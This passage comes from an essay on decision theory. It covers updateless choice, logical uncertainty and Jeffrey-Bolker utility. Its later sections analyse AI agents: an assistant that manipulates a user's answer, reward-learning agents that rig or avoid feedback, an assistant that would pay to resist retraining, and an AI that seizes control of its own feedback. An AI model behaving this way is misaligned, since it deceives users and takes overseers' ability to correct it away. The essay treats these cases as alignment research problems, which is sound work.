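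The original case has no such escape. The two camps may be answering different questions, though. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. "Which policy should I have had?" and "What should I do now?" can both have correct answers, and in this case the answers differ. Someone building an agent still has to choose between them, because the agent will either hand over the $100 or keep it.

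### The digit of pi

With a coin, it is at least clear that we should judge the plan before the toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up from later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor has found that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8. Because 8 is even, she asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, she would have given you $10,000, provided that you would pay when it is even.

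Before you compute the digit, you may reasonably give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, and paying is again worth $4,950. But the digit was always 8, and all that has changed since then is how much calculation you have done.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) applies the planner's reasoning to an AI that can't compute the digit and has to write a program that will face the predictor with enough computing power to do so. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. That is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI writes a program that pays. The program will then pay the $100 even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

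Suppose we go along with this and judge the policy from a state of ignorance in which "odd" has probability x. Paying is worth

10,000x − 100(1 − x),

which is above zero when x is more than 1/101. If Ruth has never thought about the 10,000th digit, she should pay. If she half remembers it from a printed table and is 99.5 percent sure that it is even, paying is worth −$49.50 and she should refuse. If the predictor asks about the second decimal digit, Ruth has known since school that it is 4, and she would have to go back to her state of mind as a child to find a reason to pay.

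*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that the agent act on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, who could not compute the digit. The agent would pay the predictor, but it would still compute the digit before taking an ordinary bet on it. This gives an artificial agent a starting point, but an arbitrary one, because creators who knew more digits would have built an agent that pays less often.

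A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* questioned whether the case makes sense, arguing that if you check the digit yourself and it is odd, there is no fact about what you would have done if you had found it even. Nesov suggests imagining a change to the agent's program that replaces the result of the calculation with "even" and leaves everything else alone. One of his readers preferred a simpler fix, in which the predictor considers only what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even, which she can find out by running your program on that message. This makes the case well defined, but it doesn't determine which state of ignorance to use.

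Classical Bayesians can look for an answer in their one fixed prior, because all their later beliefs derive from it. Strictly, the axioms give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent prior contains no uncertainty about the digit and gives no reason to pay. If they relax the axioms to allow for logical uncertainty, the fixed prior is still a natural basis for judging the plan.

For Jeffrey's followers, no one set of credences has special standing as the basis for choosing a plan. Ruth might choose one plan using her credences at breakfast and another using her credences at noon. *Radical Probabilism* even allows a person to "decide to have a different prior" and revise her beliefs accordingly. It is hard to see why she should then follow a plan that she computed from the old prior. She could follow whichever plan looks best today, but she could do the same tomorrow, and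 then she would be choosing again.

She can still bind herself. If at noon she foresees a case that calls for payment, she can sign a contract to pay. The relevant state of ignorance is then the one she was in when she signed. This gives her a reason to pay, but only in the cases she thought of in time.

### Changes of belief that no plan can list

A complete plan needs an entry for everything the agent might learn. Ruth can write "if the barometer falls, hire the hall", but she can't write an entry for an insight she hasn't had, because she would need to have most of the insight already to describe it in enough detail to plan for it.

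She can still plan to some extent by basing her plan on her later credences instead of on what causes them. Before thinking for an hour, she can plan to hire the hall if her credence in rain ends above 0.5, and otherwise to use the garden. She doesn't have to know what will occur to her in that hour. If she trusts her thinking, she can also use these possible credences to work out what waiting is worth, as before. But her plan amounts to doing whatever she thinks best after the hour, which is what an agent that chooses again does.

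This method covers only questions she has already thought to ask. While thinking, she may realise that she could put up a marquee, or that the river might flood the garden even if it stays dry at lunchtime. Her noon plan covers neither possibility, and it could not have used her credence about the flood because she had none.

An advance planner might reply that Ruth should now do what she *would* have planned at noon if she had thought of the flood. If she had a classical prior over every possibility, it would determine that plan, even if nobody could calculate it. But her noon credences may not determine what she would have planned. She might have come to think a flood likely or unlikely, depending on how she thought about it, and on Jeffrey's view no rule fixes which.

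### Bad priors and early commitments

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto grants that updateless choice is exactly what you need if you have a prior and only want to maximise expected value by it. He doubts that this is all an agent should want. He expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex surroundings, partly because a bad prior can trap them.

At noon, Ruth's neighbour gives rain a probability of only 0.25 if the barometer falls and 0.5 otherwise, so no plan is better for him than choosing the garden either way. Suppose he then thinks harder about past lunches and comes to agree with Ruth that the probability of rain after a fall is 0.75. If the barometer falls and he keeps to his plan, he gets the garden, which he now values at 0.25, instead of the hall, which he values at 0.5. If he chooses again, he can switch to the hall. An advance planner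 could have allowed for this with an instruction such as "if I change my mind about the barometer, follow my new opinion", but only if it had seen at the start that its opinion of barometers might be wrong and that its later thinking would deserve trust.

Soto also expects updateless agents to coordinate badly, because agents with different priors can commit to plans that clash. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both want the village hall on the same day. Each can insist or give way.

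| | He gives way | He insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives way | 2 each | Ruth 1, neighbour 3 |
| Ruth insists | Ruth 3, neighbour 1 | 0 each |

Each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will give way. Insisting is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and giving way is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If both commit on that basis before learning more, both insist and get nothing. Ruth could avoid this by waiting to see what he does and giving way if he insists. But if he knows she will wait, he can safely insist and take 3. Letting her choice depend on what she learns protects her from the worst outcome, but it also gives him some control over what she does.

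This gives an agent a motive to commit itself before it learns something that would weaken its position. Defenders of updateless choice reply that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wished, just as it can compute the digit of pi and still pay. This is a good answer for an agent whose starting credences already take sensible account of what other agents will do, but it helps Ruth and her neighbour much less, because their trouble came from the 60 percent.

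Many designs lie between the two extremes, with the agent keeping its earlier plan after some kinds of information and replanning after others. One is *open-minded updatelessness*, which supporters were still defending some months after Soto wrote. The agent judges its policies from a starting prior, but when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it extends the prior to include that possibility and plans again. Soto thinks the underlying trade-off remains, because the agent still has to guess which commitments it will regret.

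The proposal would let Ruth replan when she thinks of the flood. It is less clear what the proposal allows when she remembers that the last few days with a south-west wind ended wet. She had considered rain at noon, so no new possibility has come up, only a change in how likely she thinks rain is.

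## Whether there must be a fixed utility function to maximise

In every version of Ruth's lunch so far, only her credences changed. Her utilities stayed at 1 for a dry lunch in the garden, 0 for a wet one and 0.5 for the hall. But an hour's thought could change these numbers too. She might remember how voices echo in the hall, or that her aunt held her wedding there and would love to see it again. If her later credences need not come from a fixed prior, perhaps her choices need not come from a fixed utility function either. Whether that is right depends partly on what we assign utilities to, and the two leading foundations of expected utility theory assign them to different things.

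### Outcomes and acts in Savage's theory

Savage kept belief and value apart. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, probabilities belong to *states* of the world, which the agent doesn't control, and utilities belong to *outcomes*. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe his main result as a representation theorem: preferences among acts that satisfy certain postulates determine a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each outcome. The expected utility of an act f is

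Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summing over the states s.

Evidence changes P and leaves u alone, so the theory suits an agent with a fixed utility function.

The theorem requires preferences over a great many acts. Ruth's lunch has two states, rain and no rain, and three outcomes: a dry lunch in the garden, a wet one, and a lunch in the hall. There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to assign an outcome to each state, and she has to rank all nine. Five of them make no sense, because they give her a dry lunch in the garden when it rains or a wet one when it doesn't.

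Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a difficulty with outcomes. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how much you mind cramp depends on how likely you think it is to make you drown. Ruth's 0.5 for the hall was likewise an average over noisy and quiet lunches, so learning about the acoustics could change it.

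Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes, since a complete world leaves nothing unspecified. Ruth's utility function could then stay fixed, but she would never have considered any of the worlds it applies to. Savage applied his axioms to "small worlds", such as the decision whether to break another egg into an omelette. The outcomes in a small world are manageable, but their values depend on the agent's opinions about everything that world leaves out.

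### One set of propositions for belief and desire

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, gives probability and utility to the same propositions. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. If X and Y are incompatible, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities:

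U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose Ruth gives a probability of 0.2 to getting a letter that announces a visit from her sister, which has a desirability of 10. She gives 0.3 to getting a letter with only gossip, which has a desirability of 0. The desirability of getting a letter is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0)/0.5 = 4. If her probabilities changed to 0.4 and 0.1, the desirability of getting a letter would rise to 8, although she would feel the same about visits and gossip.

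Bolker's axioms assume that any proposition can be divided further, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without. No proposition describes a complete world, so how desirable a proposition is always depends partly on beliefs about what else may be true. The theory also doesn't use gambles. In other theories, Ruth might have to imagine that a coin landing heads would make tomorrow fine, which no coin can do. Jeffrey and Bolker combine propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability Ruth actually gives it. According to Broome, Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

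Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states one theorem on the existence of probabilities and utilities that match an agent's preferences, and another on how far the preferences determine them. The drawback is that the preferences don't generally determine a single probability function. Ruth's letters show why. Jeffrey gives a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of zero, so getting no letter must have a desirability of −4 to balance the 4 for getting one.

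| | Probability | Desirability | Another probability | Another desirability | Product in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter announcing a visit | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 6.67 | 2 |
| Letter with only gossip | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| No letter | 0.5 | −4 | 0.4 | −5 | −2 |
| A letter of either kind | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 2 |

The second pair of columns comes from multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.05U and dividing each desirability by the same factor. This doesn't change the order of any two propositions as long as the factor is always positive. So we can't tell from Ruth's preferences whether she gives the visit a probability of 0.2 or 0.3.

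Broome notes that the probabilities are unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, instead makes them unique by adding conditional prospects such as "if it rains, we eat in the hall". He treats each of Savage's acts as a set of these conditionals, with an outcome for each state. He then shows that we can get both Savage's theory and Jeffrey's by restricting a wider theory to different kinds of prospect, so we need not treat them as rivals.

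For questions about changing one's mind, though, Jeffrey's version has a practical advantage, because it can include Ruth's opinions about herself. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) sets two conditions for a framework. *Richness* requires it to include every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about the agent. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever the agent thinks impossible. They argue that Savage's framework meets neither condition, since Ruth has no credence in her own acts and must rank acts that she knows can't occur. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, "I will hire the hall" and "my credence in rain will be 0.6 at one o'clock" are ordinary propositions. Reflection needs propositions of the second kind. One reader replied that Savage's framework can be rich too, if we stretch the meaning of "state".

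Austerity causes trouble for the advance planner who pays the predictor $100 after the coin lands heads. Once the agent is certain of heads, an austere framework leaves out tails, and with it the $10,000 that justified the policy. Herrmann and colleagues accept that austerity excludes some counterfactuals. They suggest that when someone enters the wrong room of two and says "I should have entered the other", the useful part of the thought is often a lesson about similar future choices. Such a lesson gives the agent no reason to pay unless it expects to play again.

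They also separate the framework from the rule for choosing. Jeffrey's rule was to choose the act with the highest desirability, which led to paying for ignorance in Newcomb's problem, but Joyce (1999) proved a theorem in Bolker's style that gives causal decision theory a foundation too. Broome thinks that desirability can be a sound measure of value even where it gives bad advice. In his example, you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that she will choose as you do. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Broome thinks you ought to act nastily, since you get more that way whatever she does, but that it would still be good news to learn that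 you were going to be nice.

### Expectations without a function over worlds

Abram Demski, who also wrote the online essay *Radical Probabilism*, draws a stronger conclusion from this theory. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) argues that an agent needs coherent expectations of utility but doesn't need a function that assigns a utility to each complete world. The paper argues against a view that combines three assumptions: possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function over these worlds, and this function is computable. A utility function is computable if a program could read a description of any world and, in finite time, calculate its utility to any desired accuracy.

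His example is a button that you may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 whenever you do it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can describe each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that has read a million zeros still can't determine whether the utility is 10 or −10, because a 1 may come later. If you never press the button, the program will never finish. So this simple preference has no computable utility function over worlds.

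The agent doesn't need a fixed utility function, since it can assign a probability directly to "I will press the button some day". Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 of never pressing, 1/4 of pressing on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without pressing, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility falls to −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Each update takes a line of arithmetic. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it at once.

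Demski prefers to base his view on logical induction, a theory of how a program can revise its probabilities for mathematical claims as it computes. The agent may then change its expectations in any way, provided they aren't too easy to exploit with a Dutch book. It treats utility as an unknown quantity to estimate, much as it might estimate a digit of pi that it hasn't computed yet.

A reviewer whose comments appear under the post found this case weak. The reviewer agreed that an agent shouldn't have to state its preferences in terms of quarks, which it may not have heard of. But Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't specify a language for the propositions, or how observations should change their desirabilities, so it only hints at a solution. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, which can leave an agent with no best policy. For example, if pressing the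 button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, every day would be worse than the next, but never pressing it would be worst of all.

The reviewer's sharpest objection is that the expectations may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of what happens over any finite number of days by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is *ever* pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

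Demski doesn't think agents must satisfy countable additivity, because nobody can enforce it by adjusting finitely many beliefs. Without it, the agent could give "ever pressed" some other probability consistent with all its beliefs about particular days. That probability must be at least the chance of a press in the first n days, for every n, so it must be at least Chaitin's constant. Any coherent probability the agent can compute is therefore too high, making the agent overconfident that someone will press the button.

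Demski describes a similar danger in his own proposal. If delay brings a real benefit, an agent based on logical induction may put off pressing the button for ever, while coherently believing each day that it will press it eventually. He points out that we might strongly object if a system we had built did this, and counts it as a possible AI alignment problem.

Other readers defended the utility function by pointing out that it is trivial to compute if there are just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that an agent observes the button day by day, and a space with two outcomes can't represent those observations. He also conceded that he hadn't shown that utility functions are wrong, only that there is a plausibly more useful alternative to one view that includes them. That seems right. Anyone with probabilities and utilities over worlds can calculate the desirability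 of a proposition by averaging, so Jeffrey's theory allows a fixed utility function but doesn't require one.

In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, Bolker's axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time. They leave open how the agent formed those preferences and how it will change them. This answers one reader's worry that the theory brings back a fixed prior, which would be a poor fit for people who change their probabilities just by thinking.

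### Coherence between present and later values

Ruth can therefore be coherent at each time and still value the hall at 0.5 at noon and 0.7 at one o'clock. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats such changes as Jeffrey treated changes of belief, as a matter of judgment and making up one's mind rather than the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires. The next question is whether Ruth's values at noon must agree with the values she expects to have later.

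The following derivation isn't taken from any of these works. It combines Jeffrey's desirabilities with the argument for the martingale condition. Let V be how good things really are by Ruth's own values, a quantity she can only estimate. The desirability U(X) is her estimate of V on the supposition that X is true. Now imagine a contract that pays V, in units of utility, if X is true and nothing otherwise. Her fair price for it today is P(X)U(X), and tomorrow it will be P′(X)U′(X), where the dashes mark her later probability and desirability. To avoid a foreseeable loss, she must set today's price equal to the price she expects tomorrow:

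P(X)U(X) = E[P′(X)U′(X)].

The desirability of X need not equal the expected value of its later desirability. Suppose X is the proposition that Ruth's cousin will come to lunch, and Ruth expects an hour's thought to lead her to one of two equally likely conclusions. She may decide that he comes to everything out of habit, so he will probably come but it won't mean much. Or she may decide that he rarely goes out, so he will come only if he really wants to see her.

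| | He rarely goes out | He comes out of habit | Average | Coherent value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that he comes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Desirability of his coming | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Product | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If she set the desirability at 7.5 now, she would price the contract at 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 but expect to price it at 3 later. A bookmaker could exploit the gap by trading the contract and a certificate on its later price, as he did with her rain ticket, and she would lose 0.75 in either case.

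Desirability alone must equal its expected later value in two cases: when Ruth is sure that her probability for X won't change, so that it cancels from both sides, and when X is certain both now and later. Her overall estimate of how well things will turn out may rise or fall, but she can't coherently expect it to drift in a particular direction.

All this assumes that the agent's later utilities use the same scale as her present ones. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains why they may not. Suppose two equally likely worlds are worth +1 and −1, and the agent learns that the second is actual. That world is still worth −1 if the worlds keep their values, but it is now worth 0 if she follows Jeffrey in assigning zero to whatever is certain. Schwarz shows that we have to give up either the old values or Jeffrey's rule for placing the zero, and compares this to choosing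 between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The placement of zero on the utility scale doesn't affect a choice made at one time, but it matters a great deal for coherence across time. In Schwarz's example, the product of probability and utility for the second world is now 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. If the agent is about to learn which world is actual, the later product will be −1 or 0 on the old scale, which averages −0.5, as the condition requires. If the agent moves the zero, the product will be 0 in both cases, and the agent will seem to have violated the condition when it has only changed its scale.

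The unit has to stay the same as well, since an agent that doubled all its utilities would make the same choices but no longer satisfy the equation. Ruth can fix both the zero and the unit if there are two outcomes whose values she won't revise, such as 0 for the wet lunch in the garden and 1 for the dry one. If she might revise those too, her choices on the two dates aren't enough to determine which of her values changed.

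The other obstacle is that the contract may never pay. A ticket on rain pays when the weather is known, but there may never be a day when anyone can determine V. Ruth can say tomorrow how much she then values her cousin's company, but that is only a later estimate. The bookmaker avoids this problem by buying the contract back before it is due to pay. Even so, a contract that will never pay is worth only what someone will give for it, so it is a weak basis for arguing that she has misjudged how good things are. Skyrms faced the same gap with credences, and needed a Judgment Day, when all bets are settled, to get from consistent prices to the laws of probability. Such a settlement is much easier to imagine for questions about rain than for questions about what is worth wanting.

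### Choosing by an estimate that may improve

If Ruth trusts her later values, she has the same reason to think about what she wants as she had to read the barometer. At noon the garden is worth 0.6 and the hall 0.5. Suppose that spending an hour imagining a lunch in the hall won't change her credence in rain, but will change her utility for the hall to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. She will keep to the garden in the first case and hire the hall in the second, so her expected utility if she spends the hour is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 if she books the garden now. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a general theorem of this kind for refinements of value, in an extension of Jeffrey and Bolker's framework.

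Trust matters as much here as it did for beliefs. If the hall's owner will spend the hour flattering her, she may expect the same two results but think at noon that flattery has no bearing on how good the hall is. Waiting is then worth only 0.55, as with brooding, and she should book the garden.

A maximiser without a fixed utility function can therefore still maximise. It compares its options by its current expectations, and one option is to delay the choice until those expectations improve. An agent whose utilities over complete worlds are fixed and known is a special case, in which only its beliefs can improve. Ruth can have good reason to book the garden at noon if the tables will be gone by one o'clock, even if she thinks there is an even chance that another hour would change her mind about the hall. She can act only on her present estimate. That estimate already reflects the ways she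 expects to revise it, provided that she is discovering what she will later value rather than influencing it.

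## When the agent can influence what it will later believe

Until now, Ruth could choose whether to wait for a change in her credences, but she couldn't choose its direction. Some agents can choose both. They can steer themselves towards an opinion by deciding whom to ask, how to ask, or what to swallow, and must then judge which of their possible later opinions deserve trust.

### A pill and a train of thought

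Demski's radical probabilist trusts beliefs she would reach by continuing to reason, but not beliefs rearranged by a psychedelic pill. It is hard to see how an agent could tell the two apart. Checking for coherence doesn't help, since the pill might leave Ruth with beliefs as coherent as her neighbour's. Suddenness isn't a reliable sign either, because a sudden change of opinion might be an insight.

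An agent could do better with an exact description of its own reasoning, as in logical induction. In the discussion under the essay, Demski explains that a program of this kind comes to trust the results of its own algorithm, as defined mathematically, but not whatever its computer contains tomorrow, because a cosmic ray might have corrupted the calculation. But this description covers only the algorithm, not what people feed into it. One reader pointed out that people reason by talking, reading and looking around, and asked what distinguishes a corrupting influence from an ordinary one.

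Another reader asked whether the distinction follows from the axioms, or whether an agent could trust anything it came to believe. Demski admitted that it doesn't follow, and that he had used some sleight of hand. He offers the distinction as the sensible way to interpret the axioms. So an agent can regard the pill as a good way to learn about the weather without breaking any rule of coherence, provided that its present credences match what it expects to believe afterwards.

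### Asking a user and persuading one

A maximiser has a reason to exploit this freedom. Suppose an AI assistant is ordering Ruth's lunch and thinks she is equally likely to want a roast or sandwiches. The roast is worth 10 if she wants it, the sandwiches are worth 6 if she wants them, and the wrong meal is worth nothing. The assistant can ask her which she wants, or it can talk her into answering "roast". Talking her into it changes her answer but not what she would enjoy, and the assistant treats her answer as final either way.

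| What the assistant does | Value by its present beliefs | Value by the beliefs it will then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the roast without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Orders sandwiches without asking | 3 | 3 |
| Asks honestly and orders what she says | 8 | 8 |
| Talks her into saying "roast" and orders it | 5 | 10 |

If the assistant scores its options by its present beliefs, it asks her honestly, and manipulation scores no better than ordering the roast without asking. If it scores them by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, manipulation scores highest, because manipulating her will leave the assistant certain that she wants the more valuable meal.

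Partial pressure is enough for this to happen. Suppose a leading question gets the answer "roast" from everyone who wants a roast and from a fraction k of those who want sandwiches. By present beliefs the question is worth 5 + 3(1 − k) = 8 − 3k. By later beliefs it is worth 5(1 + k) + 3(1 − k) = 8 + 2k. More pressure therefore lowers the first value and raises the second. If an assistant scores its options by later beliefs, then the better it is at finding high-scoring options, the more effectively it will press her.

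The assistant also violates the martingale condition if it plans to manipulate Ruth. Its credence that she wants the roast is 0.5, and it knows that this will rise to 1. But it could remove the violation by becoming certain now that she wants the roast, because that is what it will end up believing. No bookmaker could then profit from the change, but Ruth would still have an even chance of getting the wrong lunch.

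A classical Bayesian would build the assistant to condition on everything that happened, including how it asked the question. If everybody says "roast" under enough pressure, that answer is no evidence, so the assistant's credence stays at 0.5 and the last row of the table reads 5 in both columns. The problem arises because the assistant lets Ruth's word settle the matter regardless of how it obtained her answer. A designer may still want this, because an assistant that can discount Ruth's answers can also overrule them.

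### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem for an agent that learns what to aim at while it is already acting. A *reward function* scores each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Once the history is complete, a learning process assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions. The agent maximises its expected score under the reward function it will have learned at the end, so it uses the right-hand column of the table.

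They define two properties that a learning process may have:

- It is *uninfluenceable* if the environment fixes how probable each reward function is, so that the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in.
- It is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. "Final reward function" here means the average of the candidates, weighted by their final probabilities. If the expectation depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*.

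The running example is a child who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent it asks. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favour, it learns a fact by asking either of them, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable. In an intermediate case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

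Armstrong and colleagues point out that in an unriggable process the expected reward functions form a martingale. This is stronger than the martingale condition on Ruth's credences, which requires only that her present credence equal her expected later credence, given what she thinks she will do. A child who fully intends to ask its mother can satisfy Ruth's condition by being certain of banking from the start. An unriggable process requires a single present estimate to equal the expected later estimate under *every* policy open to the agent, including those it does not intend to follow. The assistant fails this test because its expected later credence in the roast is 0.5 if it asks honestly and 1 if it manipulates Ruth, and no present credence equals both.

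Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a looser sense. For any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. Without that reinterpretation, an unriggable process can still give the agent bad incentives. In one of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Khan's worm similarly reversed what the prisoner learned without changing his average credence.

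Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward for certain, by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother lowers its score by 1 under either reward function. It will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking its father would have scored higher by both the banker's function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). The child accepts this loss to end up with the reward function that gives it a higher score. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) would lead the agent to do it.

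They then trained simulated agents on a version of the example set in a grid of twelve squares. An agent can collect money or a stethoscope, and it asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Each turn lowers its reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives the two careers equal weight. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one, and compared each agent with one that always followed the answer she would give.

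| What the agent knows beforehand | What it learns to do | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

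The first agent walks across the grid to hear an answer it already knows, because the answer doesn't count until someone gives it. The second agent is more worrying, because it can predict what its parents would tell it and avoids them so that it never has to act on the answer.

The comparison agent uses a remedy that works for any learning process. It maximises the reward that someone *would have* written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, rather than the reward that someone *will* write there an hour from now, which the agent could write itself. It can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been inside. The lunch assistant could likewise aim at whatever Ruth would have said to a neutral question, and it would then have no reason to ask a leading one. The remedy depends on the designer having picked the right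 hypothetical case and on the agent being able to work out what would have happened in it.

### An agent that will not accept correction

Scoring acts by present beliefs removes the motive to manipulate but creates a motive to resist retraining. Suppose a fault in the assistant's training has left it 95 percent sure that Ruth wants the roast, when she really wants sandwiches. Its makers notice and plan to retrain it so that it will order sandwiches. By its present beliefs, ordering the roast is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while ordering sandwiches is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, so it would give up as much as 9.2 to prevent the retraining. The same reasoning led an agent to give up value to avoid an update it distrusted. It applies equally whether the makers or a rival caterer are doing the retraining.

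The assistant might instead treat the makers' decision as evidence. If it thinks they would retrain it only if Ruth wanted sandwiches, it will welcome the retraining, or order sandwiches without waiting to be retrained. But it then has reason to defer to them only while it thinks they know something it hasn't yet taken into account. Writers on AI alignment call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

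So neither way of scoring is safe in general. Armstrong and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make learning unriggable, designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. If they expect to make mistakes, they will want to be able to correct the agent later, and the more freely they can correct it, the more the agent stands to gain by influencing them.

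### Legitimate feedback

In *Legitimate Deliberation* (November 2025), Demski looks for a middle position between the two, starting with *endorsement*. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about X if, supposing Bob's probability for X lies between a and b, hers does too. In these terms, Reflection requires an agent to endorse all its own later opinions. Demski, like Christensen and Talbott, thinks this is too much to ask of people.

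He then imagines an AI that satisfies reflection perfectly, counts its retrained successors as its later self, and predicts well how people will retrain it. Such an AI would not resist correction. If people on Wednesday are going to conclude that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it already believes this on Tuesday and shuts down. Its users would in effect get advice from their better-informed future selves. But if the AI can manipulate them into approving of the manipulation, it may do that. It might also seize control of the feedback and give itself feedback that it was right to do so. Demski concludes that in practice nobody could rely on being able to correct it.

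He attributes the problem to the AI treating all feedback as legitimate. He would train it to endorse its later beliefs only to the extent that it expects the process behind them to be legitimate. He pictures an "envelope of legitimacy" containing the situations in which the AI would keep getting honest feedback. When it considers a plan that leads outside the envelope, such as misleading its users, it gives no weight to the conclusions it would reach there. Inside the envelope, it accepts correction, including shutdown, and neither seeks nor avoids feedback.

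For the lunch assistant, this means scoring an honest question at 8 and manipulation at only 5, while still letting Ruth's honest answer overturn a firm opinion. Legitimacy is hard to describe. Demski expects it to be as complicated as human values, and lists dozens of features that might count towards it, from valid logic and few assumptions to a fair trial and a chance for people to object. He also warns against training an AI to maximise endorsement, because the option people would endorse most strongly probably exploits a flaw in how they judge. Legitimacy is meant to be the ideal that people try to track when they endorse something.

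Since nobody can write this ideal down, Demski wants people and AI systems to improve their understanding of it together. To argue that this is safe, he would have to show that a roughly legitimate agent tends to become more legitimate, so that errors shrink over time. He can't yet show this, and admits that ruling out many ways of manipulating people while missing a few could easily be catastrophic. The agent may also misjudge what is legitimate. If it wrongly classes a certain kind of correction as tampering, it will reject the feedback that would have corrected it, as the assistant with the faulty training would.

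The replies to the post dispute whether errors would shrink. One reader thinks that ideas of legitimacy conflict, both between people and within one person, and that slightly different starting points would lead to incompatible results, leaving no single target to approach. This reader would accept the lack of a guarantee and make whatever choices seem legitimate locally. Another reader would apply legitimacy to communication between the parts of an agent, so that one part could explore a dangerous line of reasoning while the others were shielded from it. A third reply treats legitimacy as one aspect of *coherent extrapolated volition*, the older proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Its writer expects legitimacy to be a more robust target than willingness to accept correction, though perhaps still a fragile one.

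The first reply seems the most damaging, because it applies even if everyone is honest. It also brings back a problem for Jeffrey's followers, since coherence does not require two people to trust each other's reasoning.

### Drift in the probabilities of language models

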